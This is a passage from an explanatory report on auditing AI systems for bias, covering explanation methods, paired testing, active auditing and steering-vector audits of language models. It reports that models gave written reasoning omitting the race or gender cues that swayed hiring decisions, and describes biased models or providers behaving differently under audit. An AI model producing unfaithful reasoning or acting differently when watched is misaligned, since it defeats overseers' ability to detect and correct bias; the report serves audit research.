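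A group can get worse explanations from an AI system in one place but not in another. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill and explains its ratings. The researchers trained it on data from the University of Southern California and then applied it at two other hospitals. They scored the reliability of its explanations from 0 to 1 and compared surgeons operating on prostate glands of different sizes. For needle handling, the explanations scored 0.54 and 0.47 for the two groups at the university, 0.63 for both at the second hospital, and 0.58 and 0.63 at the third, where the disadvantage was reversed. Gland size is not a protected attribute, but disadvantages by sex or race could vary between hospitals in the same way. A hospital that buys such a system should therefore test the explanations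 on its own staff instead of relying on the developer's figures.

### Whether explanations help people notice bias

Explanations can protect people from a biased system only if the person reading them notices the problem and acts on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

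According to HealthDay (2023), each participant assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI input, to establish a baseline. In some of the others, the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations revealed this bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

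Clinicians were accurate about 73% of the time without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a standard model with explanations raised that accuracy by more than four percentage points. It also reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine with them, so the explanations recovered only about two points. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means, which may be hard for someone who has never seen how such a model fails. Written cases also lack the time pressure of a ward, so the results could be better or worse in practice.

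Explanations may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and highlighted images. The improvement from adding highlighted images was not statistically significant. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews research on AI advice more broadly and finds that explanations often failed to help people tell good advice from bad, and in many studies made them worse at it. In some experiments, people with explained advice outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone, so the effect probably depends on whether people can use the explanation to check the answer.

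People often look for the wrong cue when they check a decision for bias. Deck and colleagues discuss experiments by their co-author Jakob Schoeffer on how explanations affect fairness when people can overrule an AI. They conclude that popular attribution methods do not reliably help people make fairer decisions. LIME and SHAP indicate whether a system uses a sensitive feature, such as sex, and people may take this as a sign that its advice is unfair. They might then overrule correct recommendations that use sex and accept wrong ones that use a proxy for it. For example, a recruiter who sees "sex: 0" next to a low score has no reason to suspect the line about employment gaps, which can be a proxy for sex.

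A small newer study suggests that the form of the explanation matters. Wang and colleagues showed annotators 48 comments with explanations of the models' verdicts and asked how far each verdict seemed to rest on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with measured unfairness when the explanations were occlusion scores without signs, and 0.34 with signs. The correlation was only 0.12 for an L2 gradient method, even though annotators found its explanations the easiest to understand. With so few comments and only six annotators, these figures are rough, but they suggest that an organisation should not choose an explanation method by asking users which one they like.

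Asking affected people whether a decision felt fair is no better a test. Deck and colleagues cite research in which perceptions of fairness depended mainly on whether the person got a favourable result, and people tended to consider a rejection unfair whatever explanation came with it. In another study, explanations increased trust even after the researchers had presented the system as unfair. People rated a system as less fair when explanations helped them understand that it was biased, so a drop in perceived fairness can mean that the explanations are working.

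## What can be learned without access to a system's internals

Outside assessors rarely get as much access as Obermeyer's team had to the hospital algorithm and its patients' records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most third-party assessments of leading AI developers rely on public information and publicly available products. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and model designs, though some release parts of their work openly.

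### Six levels of access

The table shows what an assessor of the résumé ranker could do with each kind of access.

| Access | What becomes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Checking the reported selection rates, ratios and sample sizes | Groups, periods and metrics that the firm left out |
| Decision logs | Selection rates; error rates, if the firm recorded outcomes; surrogate models | How the ranker would treat an application nobody sent |
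| Queries | Paired tests, counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP | Guarantees about untested inputs |
| Queries with scores | Measuring shifts too small to change a decision; calibration, if outcomes are known | Which internal computation caused a shift |
| Internal access | Integrated gradients, guided searches for failures, experiments that retrain the model | Why the developers built it this way, and what recruiters do with it |
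| Training data and documentation | Tracing a gap to missing groups or a badly chosen target | How the finished model behaves, unless the assessor can also run it |

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results, but the published results can convey little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may leave out some historical data if the summary discloses this, and that the rules don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. A reader who sees an impact ratio of 0.85 may therefore not know whether it describes the software's recommendations or the people who got interviews.

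Logs can include what recruiters did with the scores, which an auditor cannot learn by querying the ranker alone. Some regulators can also expect to get logs. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, point out that the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's training, validation and testing data, but normally no right to submit new inputs.

An assessor can learn much more from queries if the system returns scores, because a two-point penalty for a name is then visible in every pair of applications, including those far from the cut-off.

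Training data and documentation can explain a problem that tests have found. Cen and Alur describe a version of Facebook's news feed that weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes" when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and an early review of the training procedure might have prompted the company to reconsider. But the same data and procedure can produce many different models, so neither shows how the finished model behaves.

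A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. An assessor may have the ranker's weights but no logs, and so cannot tell whether recruiters follow its scores. The usual labels do not make such differences clear. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of a system's actions without the weights, which is what a firm using a vendor's model typically has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same term for limited access to internals, such as activations and the probabilities behind each output. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for code, data and internal test results. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could see.

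### Paired testing

In a *paired test*, an assessor submits two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the first name on a résumé. Suppose an assessor submits 1,000 pairs, each with one version for group A and one for group B. The ranker accepts both versions in 472 pairs and rejects both in 488. It accepts only the A version in 28 pairs and only the B version in 12.

The acceptance rates are 50% and 48.4%. If they came from two separate samples of 1,000 applicants, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. But pairing removes differences in qualifications, so only the 40 pairs with different decisions matter. Without bias, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either group. The test statistic is (28 − 12)² / 40 = 6.4, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

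Some systems, including many language models, can give different answers to the same input. When testing such a system, the assessor should also submit pairs of identical résumés. If 40 in 1,000 of these pairs also get different decisions, the name probably did not cause most of the 40 changes seen between résumés with different names, although the 28–12 split would still suggest a bias.

The inputs in a paired test are partly artificial. Rawal and colleagues note that methods based on altered inputs assume a system responds to them as it does to real ones. This assumption may be false if a swapped name clashes with the rest of the résumé, or if the hiring process checks applicants against outside records, which an invented person would not have.

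The signal used to indicate group membership may also be imperfect. The models in the 2024 résumé experiment, for example, may have reacted partly to how rare the names were. Weak signals can hide bias. If the ranker associates only half the names with the intended group, a real gap of four points may appear as two.

Finally, a test covers only the combinations of inputs it includes. Rawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano pick information technology workers from a set of résumés that also included chefs, teachers and construction workers. As in an earlier study with an older model, race, gender and political orientation had a negligible effect. But when the alternative to a network administrator is a chef, a name is unlikely to change the decision. Choosing between two similar administrators, one with a gap in her work history, would be a harder test.

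### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an assessor draws 1,000 applicants at random from last year's pool, swaps the signal in each application, and finds no change in any decision. The true rate of changed decisions could still be above zero. If it is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random queries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

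(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

The limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries. For a ranker that processes 200,000 applications a year, a limit of 0.3% corresponds to 600 people. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 queries.

The limit applies only to the sampled population as a whole. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants were women over 60, the same formula would give a limit of 14% for that group. The limit does not cover applicants for a new kind of job, or the ranker after an update. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that the conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

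Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. If one application in a million triggers a fault, 1,000 random queries have a 0.1% chance of including one. An assessor can instead target borderline applicants or cases from complaints, and a single failure found this way proves that the fault exists. But if a targeted search finds nothing, the formula no longer applies, because the queries were not a random sample.

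### Choosing queries to save effort

An auditor needs many random queries to estimate a gap in selection rates precisely. With 500 applicants from each group and selection rates near 50%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many queries. In *active auditing*, the auditor uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

Suppose the auditor knows that a ranker accepts applicants whose years of experience exceed a cut-off, and that the cut-off differs for men and women. If the ranker accepts a man with four years and rejects one with two, the auditor only needs to query men with between two and four years to find the men's cut-off. After finding both cut-offs, the auditor can calculate the selection rates from the applicants' experience without further queries.

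Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extend this idea to more complicated systems. Their auditor tries to learn only how the system treats one group relative to another, without reconstructing the whole system. For two groups, a *bias probe* is a function that takes one person from each group and gives the difference between their decisions:

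*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *h*(*x*₁) − *h*(*x*₂)

Here *h* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so *f* is 1, 0 or −1. Unlike in a paired test, the two people don't have to be alike. The average of *f* over random pairs equals the gap in selection rates.

The auditor starts with a set of candidate probes and draws pairs at random. If all the remaining candidates agree on a pair, the auditor skips it. If they disagree, the auditor queries the system and discards every candidate that got the answer wrong. At the end, the auditor can use any surviving candidate to produce the estimate.

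Ajarra and Basu prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen probe is wrong on at most a share *ε* of pairs. A wrong answer is off by at most 2, so the probe's average gap is within 2*ε* of the real one. The auditor has to draw about this many pairs:

*n* = (*D* + log(4/*δ*)) / *ε*

*D* measures how varied the candidate probes are. The auditor may need to query far fewer pairs, roughly *s* × log(*en*/*s*). Here *e* is about 2.72, and *s* is the largest number of pairs that could each be the only difference between one reference candidate and another. When *s* is small, making *ε* ten times smaller requires ten times as many pairs but adds only about 2.3 × *s* queries, ignoring constant factors. When *s* is infinite, the guarantee offers no saving over querying every pair.

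The proof assumes that one of the candidates matches the real system exactly. That is reasonable for a simple scoring formula whose general form the auditor knows, but nobody could confidently list the candidates for a commercial language model that reads résumés.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on models they had trained themselves, using COMPAS, German credit and student data. They report lower error for the same number of queries, not the percentage of queries avoided. After 1,000 queries, the method generally had much lower error than random sampling or reconstructing the model, although reconstruction sometimes reached zero. On COMPAS, an earlier active method had an error of 0.000046 and the new one 0.0000213. Both are below a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference would not matter to an employer.

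The method is also meant to protect the owner's secrets, since an answer of 0 does not reveal whether the system accepted both people or rejected both. But the protection is only partial, because an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions.

### Auditing a copy

An assessor who has logs but cannot query the system can train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and then query the surrogate. A surrogate that people can read serves as an explanation itself. Surrogates are often opaque too, however, so the assessor applies a method such as SHAP to them. Errors can then come from both the surrogate and the explanation method.

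Two copies of a system can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose a shop ranks its own brand first and is that brand's only seller, while other sellers supply all the other brands. One copy might learn to use the brand and another the seller, and their predictions would match on every real listing. But SHAP tests artificial listings, such as an own-brand product from an outside seller. The copies' predictions differ on those, so SHAP attributes the ranking to the brand in one copy and to the seller in the other. Nobody can tell from the logs which copy resembles the shop's system.

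Rawal and colleagues examined this problem using a 2021 investigation of Amazon by the news organisation The Markup. The Markup had collected the top two products from searches on the site and trained a copy to predict which came first. According to SHAP, the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. Rawal and colleagues trained four more copies on the same data, and all five, including The Markup's, predicted the top product correctly about 69% to 72% of the time. The Amazon brand feature ranked first in every copy, but the features that came next differed.

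The main finding of the investigation therefore held across the copies, but the order of the other features varied between them. The copies had similar accuracy but may have made different predictions, since two models that are each wrong on 30% of pairs can disagree on as many as 60%. Some of the differences in feature order may arise because the copies imitate Amazon differently, and none of them imitates it very well.

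Rawal and colleagues propose a method called *Rule of Thumb* (RoT), which measures how well each feature predicts the system's real outputs. It fits a formula of this form:

output ≈ *F*(*G* + sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) over the known features)

*G* is the best guess when nothing is known about the case, and *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is how much learning the value of feature *j* should change that guess. For yes-or-no outputs, *F* turns the total into a probability. During fitting, the software repeatedly hides random features so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from the remaining ones.

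RoT needs no new queries, whereas by default SHAP uses 500 and LIME 5,000 to explain one prediction of a language model. RoT also resists the attack that Slack and colleagues demonstrated, in which a biased model gives unbiased outputs on artificial inputs. In each of ten experiments with such models, RoT ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases. SHAP and LIME did so in more than 5% of cases only once.

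Rawal and colleagues say that RoT works without a copy of the system. This is true in that nobody queries a substitute on artificial listings, but the formula is still a model fitted to Amazon's outputs, and the form chosen for it affects the result.

On the Amazon data, RoT also ranked the brand first, but it assigned substantial importance to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the copies had missed. Rawal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Amazon may favour products it sells over the same products from other merchants. The evidence does not establish this, because the top two results of a search need not be the same product, and Amazon's offers might rank higher because they are cheaper or more often in stock. RoT can also assign importance to a feature that the system never uses, because when the software hides the brand during fitting, the seller becomes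 a useful clue to the brand.

Rawal and colleagues accept that RoT shows prediction and not causation, but argue that competition law does not always require proof of a cause. The finding may therefore be useful to a regulator deciding whether to investigate. Testing whether the seller affects the ranking would require changing the seller on otherwise identical listings, which Amazon could do far more easily than an outsider.

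### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors depend on their own ideas about what might go wrong. They cannot test components separately, such as a filter that hides a model's bad outputs. Explanations based on queries are often misleading, and finding a failure does little to help repair it.

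With internal access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, and can retrain a model to see whether unwanted abilities return. They can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. For example, to check whether a chatbot panders to users' politics, an auditor could test whether its activations reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they do not, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a list of neutral answers. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains unsolved.

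Cen and Alur view queries more favourably. They regard query access as the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the actual model, which training data or a description of its design cannot provide. Auditors can also use the same test on very different systems and try situations that have not yet occurred. But Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether developers followed good practice, and that some audits need more than query access.

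The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest, and the access an auditor needs depends largely on the claim being tested. Random queries can estimate the gap in a ranker's selection rates as precisely as the budget allows. They cannot prove that no application will ever trigger discrimination, and neither, so far, can internal access for large models. Internal access mainly makes the search for failures more effective. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues argue in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* that auditors have to see how the developers trained a model to verify that it learned to use one feature as a proxy for a missing protected attribute.

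Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model and misuse it. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret, and note that more access makes it easier for an auditor to rebuild the system. These concerns are serious, but they also apply to query access, because people can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers.

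Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard:

- *Technical:* auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. They might first develop the tests on a mock model. The company still has to screen requests, since some combinations of internal values would allow someone to reconstruct the weights.
- *Physical:* auditors work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
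- *Legal:* contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Brundage and colleagues include similar arrangements in their four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced AI developers. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a general baseline, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A small firm that sells a hiring tool would need a cheaper audit, though supervised access on its premises might well be practical.

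### When a provider treats auditors differently

Cen and Alur write that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor and ordinary users reach the same system. A provider could recognise the auditor's account and send its queries to a different model. It could also correct the answers to known test questions without fixing the underlying fault.

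Buckley and colleagues propose keeping the test data secret. A regulator's server would send cases to the developer's system, and the developer would know the purpose and structure of the test but not the cases. This would make it harder for the developer to prepare answers, but it would not prove that the system taking the test is the one customers use, because the developer runs that side of the connection.

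Ajarra and Basu adapted their method for owners who falsify some answers. The auditor queries many similar pairs and uses the most common answer. In one test on COMPAS data, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 percentage points when the owner could falsify each answer with a probability of 40%. The guarantee holds only if that probability is below one half for every query, so it does not cover an owner who substitutes another model for the whole audit.

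An auditor with both logs and query access can check whether the provider has substituted a different system for the audit by resubmitting past applications and comparing the answers with the original decisions. An update or random variation could also cause differences, so the provider would need to keep the version that made those decisions. Auditors can also send some queries through ordinary customer accounts, if the terms of service allow it.

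## Testing language models in realistic settings and from the inside

An auditor with access to the same language model as its customers can still get a misleading result by asking questions that no customer would ask. Most of the methods described so far suit a system that makes one kind of decision from a fixed list of inputs, and language models fit that description poorly. Group metrics are calculated from decisions, but a model that comments on an applicant produces a paragraph, which someone must first convert into a yes, a no or a score. One firm may use a model to rank résumés and another to answer patients' questions, and each use needs its own test. Small changes in wording can also change the output, so a test result applies to the model together with its instructions.

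Auditing is also harder when inputs imply group membership without stating it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compares two tests of a hiring filter. An auditor can check whether the filter rejects people without a required PhD by trying every level of education. But there is no complete list of inputs that signal gender, because a model may infer it from a name, a hobby, a job title or a style of writing.

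Researchers have tried two ways around these problems. One is to make the test inputs more realistic, and the other is to directly change the model's internal representation of race or sex and see how its decisions change.

### Hiring tests with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models that seem unbiased in simple hiring tests stay that way when the prompt resembles a real one. They took 111 real résumés of IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Each model then decided whether to interview each candidate. They tested three commercial model families (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet) and four models with downloadable weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes).

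Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. The researchers wrote or borrowed four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity, and averaged the results across them. One of the four explicitly forbade discrimination both for and against historically disadvantaged groups.

These instructions worked with simple prompts, and the four downloadable models showed racial differences in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, a description of the company's culture copied from the public careers page of Meta or General Motors, and, in some cases, the job's location. With the Meta details, the gap for Mistral rose from 2 to 11 points, and all three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

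Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across all the experiments, the average gaps reached 12 points, and a few combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Nobody could have predicted from the simple test which combinations would produce large gaps.

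Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. This is the opposite of the main result in Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 résumé study, but it matches what Gao and colleagues found in later chat models. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted it. The gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

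The realistic prompts may have revealed an existing preference as much as created one. Suppose a model in effect gives résumés with certain names a three-point bonus. If only 10 of 1,000 résumés miss the cut-off by three points or less, the bonus changes 10 decisions and produces a gap in acceptance rates of one percentage point. If a stricter cut-off leaves 80 résumés that close, the same bonus produces a gap of eight points. The models did become stricter between the simple and realistic settings, with Mistral's acceptance rate falling from 86.9% to 39.7% and the smaller Gemma-3's from 85.6% to 53.5%.

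Whatever the explanation, an employer that interviews one applicant in ten should test the model at that level of selectivity, with the prompt it will actually use. The experiment was only partly realistic, since most prompts had no detailed job description. It covered two races and two sexes, and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

#### College as a signal of race

The models still showed bias when names were removed. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are white (Georgetown or Emory). The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

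The researchers acknowledge that a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. Their best evidence that race was involved comes from the internal intervention described below, which reduced the gap even though they built it from separate examples that did not concern these colleges.

### What the written reasoning left out

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, often called a *chain of thought*. Some researchers have proposed monitoring this text to catch undesirable behaviour. The text has to meet the same test of faithfulness as any other explanation, even though it seems to explain each decision without a separate explanation method.

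Karvonen and Marks searched the commercial models' reasoning for words about race or gender in the settings where outcomes were biased, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a mode trained to reason at length, because earlier work suggested that such reasoning might be more faithful. The model selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal changed the decision, and the reasoning again never mentioned race or gender.

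In one pair of résumés, for example, the same military and engineering record appeared under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker." For Williams, the model wrote that government experience was transferable and recommended an interview. For Baker, it treated the same experience as a weakness and recommended rejection. It criticized the résumé's format in both cases. A recruiter who read only one of these responses would have no reason to suspect that the name had mattered, but an auditor comparing the two can see the contradiction.

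Some of the 63 reversals may be random, but chance would not favour one group, so it cannot explain the whole gap. At least some of the reasoning therefore left out something that affected the decision.

Written reasoning can still affect the model's decisions, even when it explains them incompletely. Asking for it removed the racial gap in the Meta setting. Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on the task. A model may have to write down its steps to solve a hard problem that requires several of them, but it can judge a résumé without doing so and still produce a plausible justification.

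They also looked inside some models and found, in the later layers, features related to race or gender among those influencing the decision, although the written reasoning mentioned neither. They tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, so they drew no strong conclusion. All this evidence comes from one task and from models of 2024 and 2025. It shows that reasoning that doesn't mention race is not evidence of equal treatment, but it doesn't provide a rate of unfaithfulness for current models.

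### Neutralising race and sex in the activations

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information a model would need to take race into account, instead of telling it to ignore race. At each layer, a language model has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. Moving the activations along that direction strengthens the concept, and moving them the other way weakens it or turns it into its opposite.

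To find a direction for race, the researchers ran each model on short invented scenarios about white and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. They took the difference between the averages, divided each number by its usual variation, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They did the same for sex. For activations *v* and a direction *u*, they then calculated new activations:

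*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

Here *v* · *u* is the position of the activations along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 6 for white-associated texts and 2 for Black-associated ones, *b* is 4, so résumés at 5.5 and 3 both move to 4. The parts of the activations at right angles to the direction stay the same. The researchers applied this edit for both race and sex, at every layer and every word.

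The edit cut the gaps in all four downloadable models to below 2.5 percentage points, and typically to under one, even in the college experiment, where gaps had reached 7.6 points. It also transferred from the invented scenarios to real résumés. A related method that Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan used in 2025 was less effective. According to Karvonen and Marks, it roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly on differently worded prompts.

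The side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral lost 0.1 percentage points and Gemma-2 lost 0.5, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. Average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points in the simple hiring test, but in the realistic setting the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but correction alone can hardly explain a 13.5-point rise in the average rate. If removing a 12-point gap leaves both groups somewhere between their old rates, the average moves by six points at most. Removing an equally large gap between the sexes as well would raise that limit only to 12 points. The edit almost certainly also made this model more lenient in general, and an employer would want to check whether it still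 picks the better candidates.

The method also requires internal access, so a firm that rents a commercial model cannot use it without the vendor's help.

### Six steps of a white-box sensitivity audit

Cyberey and colleagues use a similar idea to look for bias rather than remove it. They call their method a *white-box* audit, meaning the auditor has full access to the model's internals. In their running example, a bank asks a language model whether loan applicants are good or bad credit risks.

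1. The auditor determines the context, including who uses the model, what goes in and what comes out.
2. The auditor defines requirements, each saying that the output should or should not depend on some concept. The bank's ratings should not depend on gender.
3. The auditor builds test cases, here by turning tables of applicants' finances into written profiles that do not state the applicant's sex.
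4. The auditor finds a *steering vector*, a direction that represents the concept inside this particular model.
5. The auditor pushes each profile's activations along that vector by different amounts and records the ratings.
6. The auditor calculates how sensitive the ratings were and compares the result with a limit.

The first three steps resemble context specification and depend just as much on someone knowing the deployment. The other three need no new test sentences about men and women because the manipulation takes place inside the model.

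#### Finding and applying the vector

To find a gender vector, the researchers used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes, some with explicit words such as "she" and others with only stereotyped traits. They used the model's own output probabilities to measure how strongly it associated each sentence with women or men. They then compared each sentence's activations with the average for neutral sentences, gave more weight to sentences with stronger associations, and took the difference between the feminine and masculine sides. They used a separate set of sentences to choose the best layer and set the vector's length.

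For race, they used sentences in two dialects, African American Language and White Mainstream English. Some came from Twitter, with human translations into the other dialect, and some were machine translations.

If *h* stands for the activations produced by a loan profile, the steered activations are:

*h*′ = *h* − *ρu* + *λv*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *u* is the unit vector in the same direction. The first change, −*ρu*, removes any gender signal already in the profile, so that every applicant starts from a neutral point. The second adds a chosen amount of signal, set by *λ*, which ranges from −1, where the profile is as masculine as the model's usual range allows, to 1, where it is as feminine as that range allows. The researchers tried 11 values of *λ*, in steps of 0.2.

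They then fitted a straight line through the outputs. The *sensitivity score* is its slope, the average change in output for each unit of *λ*. If the predicted probability of bad credit falls steadily from 35% at *λ* = −1 to 25% at *λ* = 1, the score is −5 percentage points. A model meets a requirement not to depend on gender if the absolute value of the score is below a limit the auditor considers negligible.

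An average slope can hide opposite effects. If steering towards the feminine end raises the predicted risk by five points for self-employed applicants and lowers it by five points for an equal number of employees, the score is zero and the model passes. Reporting the spread of slopes across applicants, or the slopes for separate groups, would reveal such differences.

### Four simulated decision tasks

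The researchers compared steering with ordinary input tests on four invented uses.

| Task | What the model decides | How the input test signals the group |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial | Whether to convict a defendant, and whether to impose life imprisonment or death | The dialect of one sentence the defendant spoke, which is the only evidence |
| Credit scoring | Whether each of 1,000 German loan applicants is a good or bad risk | The applicant's stated sex |
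| University admissions | Whether to admit an applicant, given grades, activities and recommendation letters | The applicant's first name |
| Medical | The answer to a medical examination question about a patient | The patient's stated sex or ethnicity |

The experiments used three general models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three specialised ones for law, finance and medicine. These are small by current standards, and the first task is deliberately artificial, since no court should decide a punishment from a single sentence of text. A high score on this task shows that a model responds to race or dialect, but not how courts would use the model.

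In the admissions and medical tasks, most models showed differences of less than one percentage point by either method. The researchers included these results to show that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The two methods gave different results on the other two tasks. On credit scoring, stating the applicant's sex changed Llama's average rating by 0.69 points, but its sensitivity score was 5.11, and masculine profiles were more likely to get a bad rating. On convictions, the results for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, differed by 2.91 points between dialects, but its sensitivity score was 19.66.

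The paper defines these two kinds of figure on different scales. The input test compares men with women, while the score covers the distance from neutral to one extreme, which is half the distance between the extremes. A score of 5.11 therefore corresponds to a difference of about ten points between the most masculine and most feminine profiles.

### Checking the scores against other tests

Cyberey and colleagues ran several checks on whether the high scores reflect real bias. In the most useful one, they returned to ordinary inputs. They took first names from American birth records, calculated the share of babies with each name who were girls, and inserted the names into the loan profiles without stating anyone's sex. A name's position along the gender vector correlated with its share of girls at 0.70 to 0.82, so the vector does carry information about gender.

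The table shows the gender differences in predicted bad credit. Negative figures mean the model gave women fewer bad ratings than men. The last column gives the scores from the original vector and from a second vector the researchers built from a different collection of texts.

| Model | Sex stated | Names almost exclusive to one sex | Names at least about 90% one sex | Steering, two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
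| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 | −5.11 and −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 | −2.36 and −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 | −1.17 and −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 | −3.66 and −2.15 |

The results for Llama and Fin-Llama3 support the steering method. Strongly gendered names produced differences in the direction that steering had indicated, while stating the applicant's sex suggested almost no bias in Llama and the opposite bias in Fin-Llama3. An auditor who only changed "male" to "female" would have missed the bias that the names revealed. For Qwen, changing the stated sex gave about the same answer as steering.

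The drop between the two columns of names is harder to explain. Most people would recognise a name given to girls 95% of the time as female, yet adding such names cut Llama's gap from 4.26 points to 1.26. Names that belong exclusively to one sex may also differ in other ways, such as ethnicity or popularity, and the model may have responded to those differences. A bank's applicants have names of every kind, so its gap could be much closer to 1.26 points.

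The researchers also checked whether steering disturbs information that the model should use. They calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from each financial variable, such as credit history or length of employment. Steering changed each main variable's share by at most 0.01, while stating the applicant's sex changed the shares by up to 0.02 and adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that the gender vector does not simply disrupt the information in the loan profile, though it does not show that the vector contains only gender information.

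#### When the tests give opposite answers

The judicial task gives more reason to doubt the scores. The researchers repeated the input test with prompts that stated the defendant's race and the steering with a second race vector. Positive figures in this table mean more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Dialect as the signal | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, second vector |
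|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

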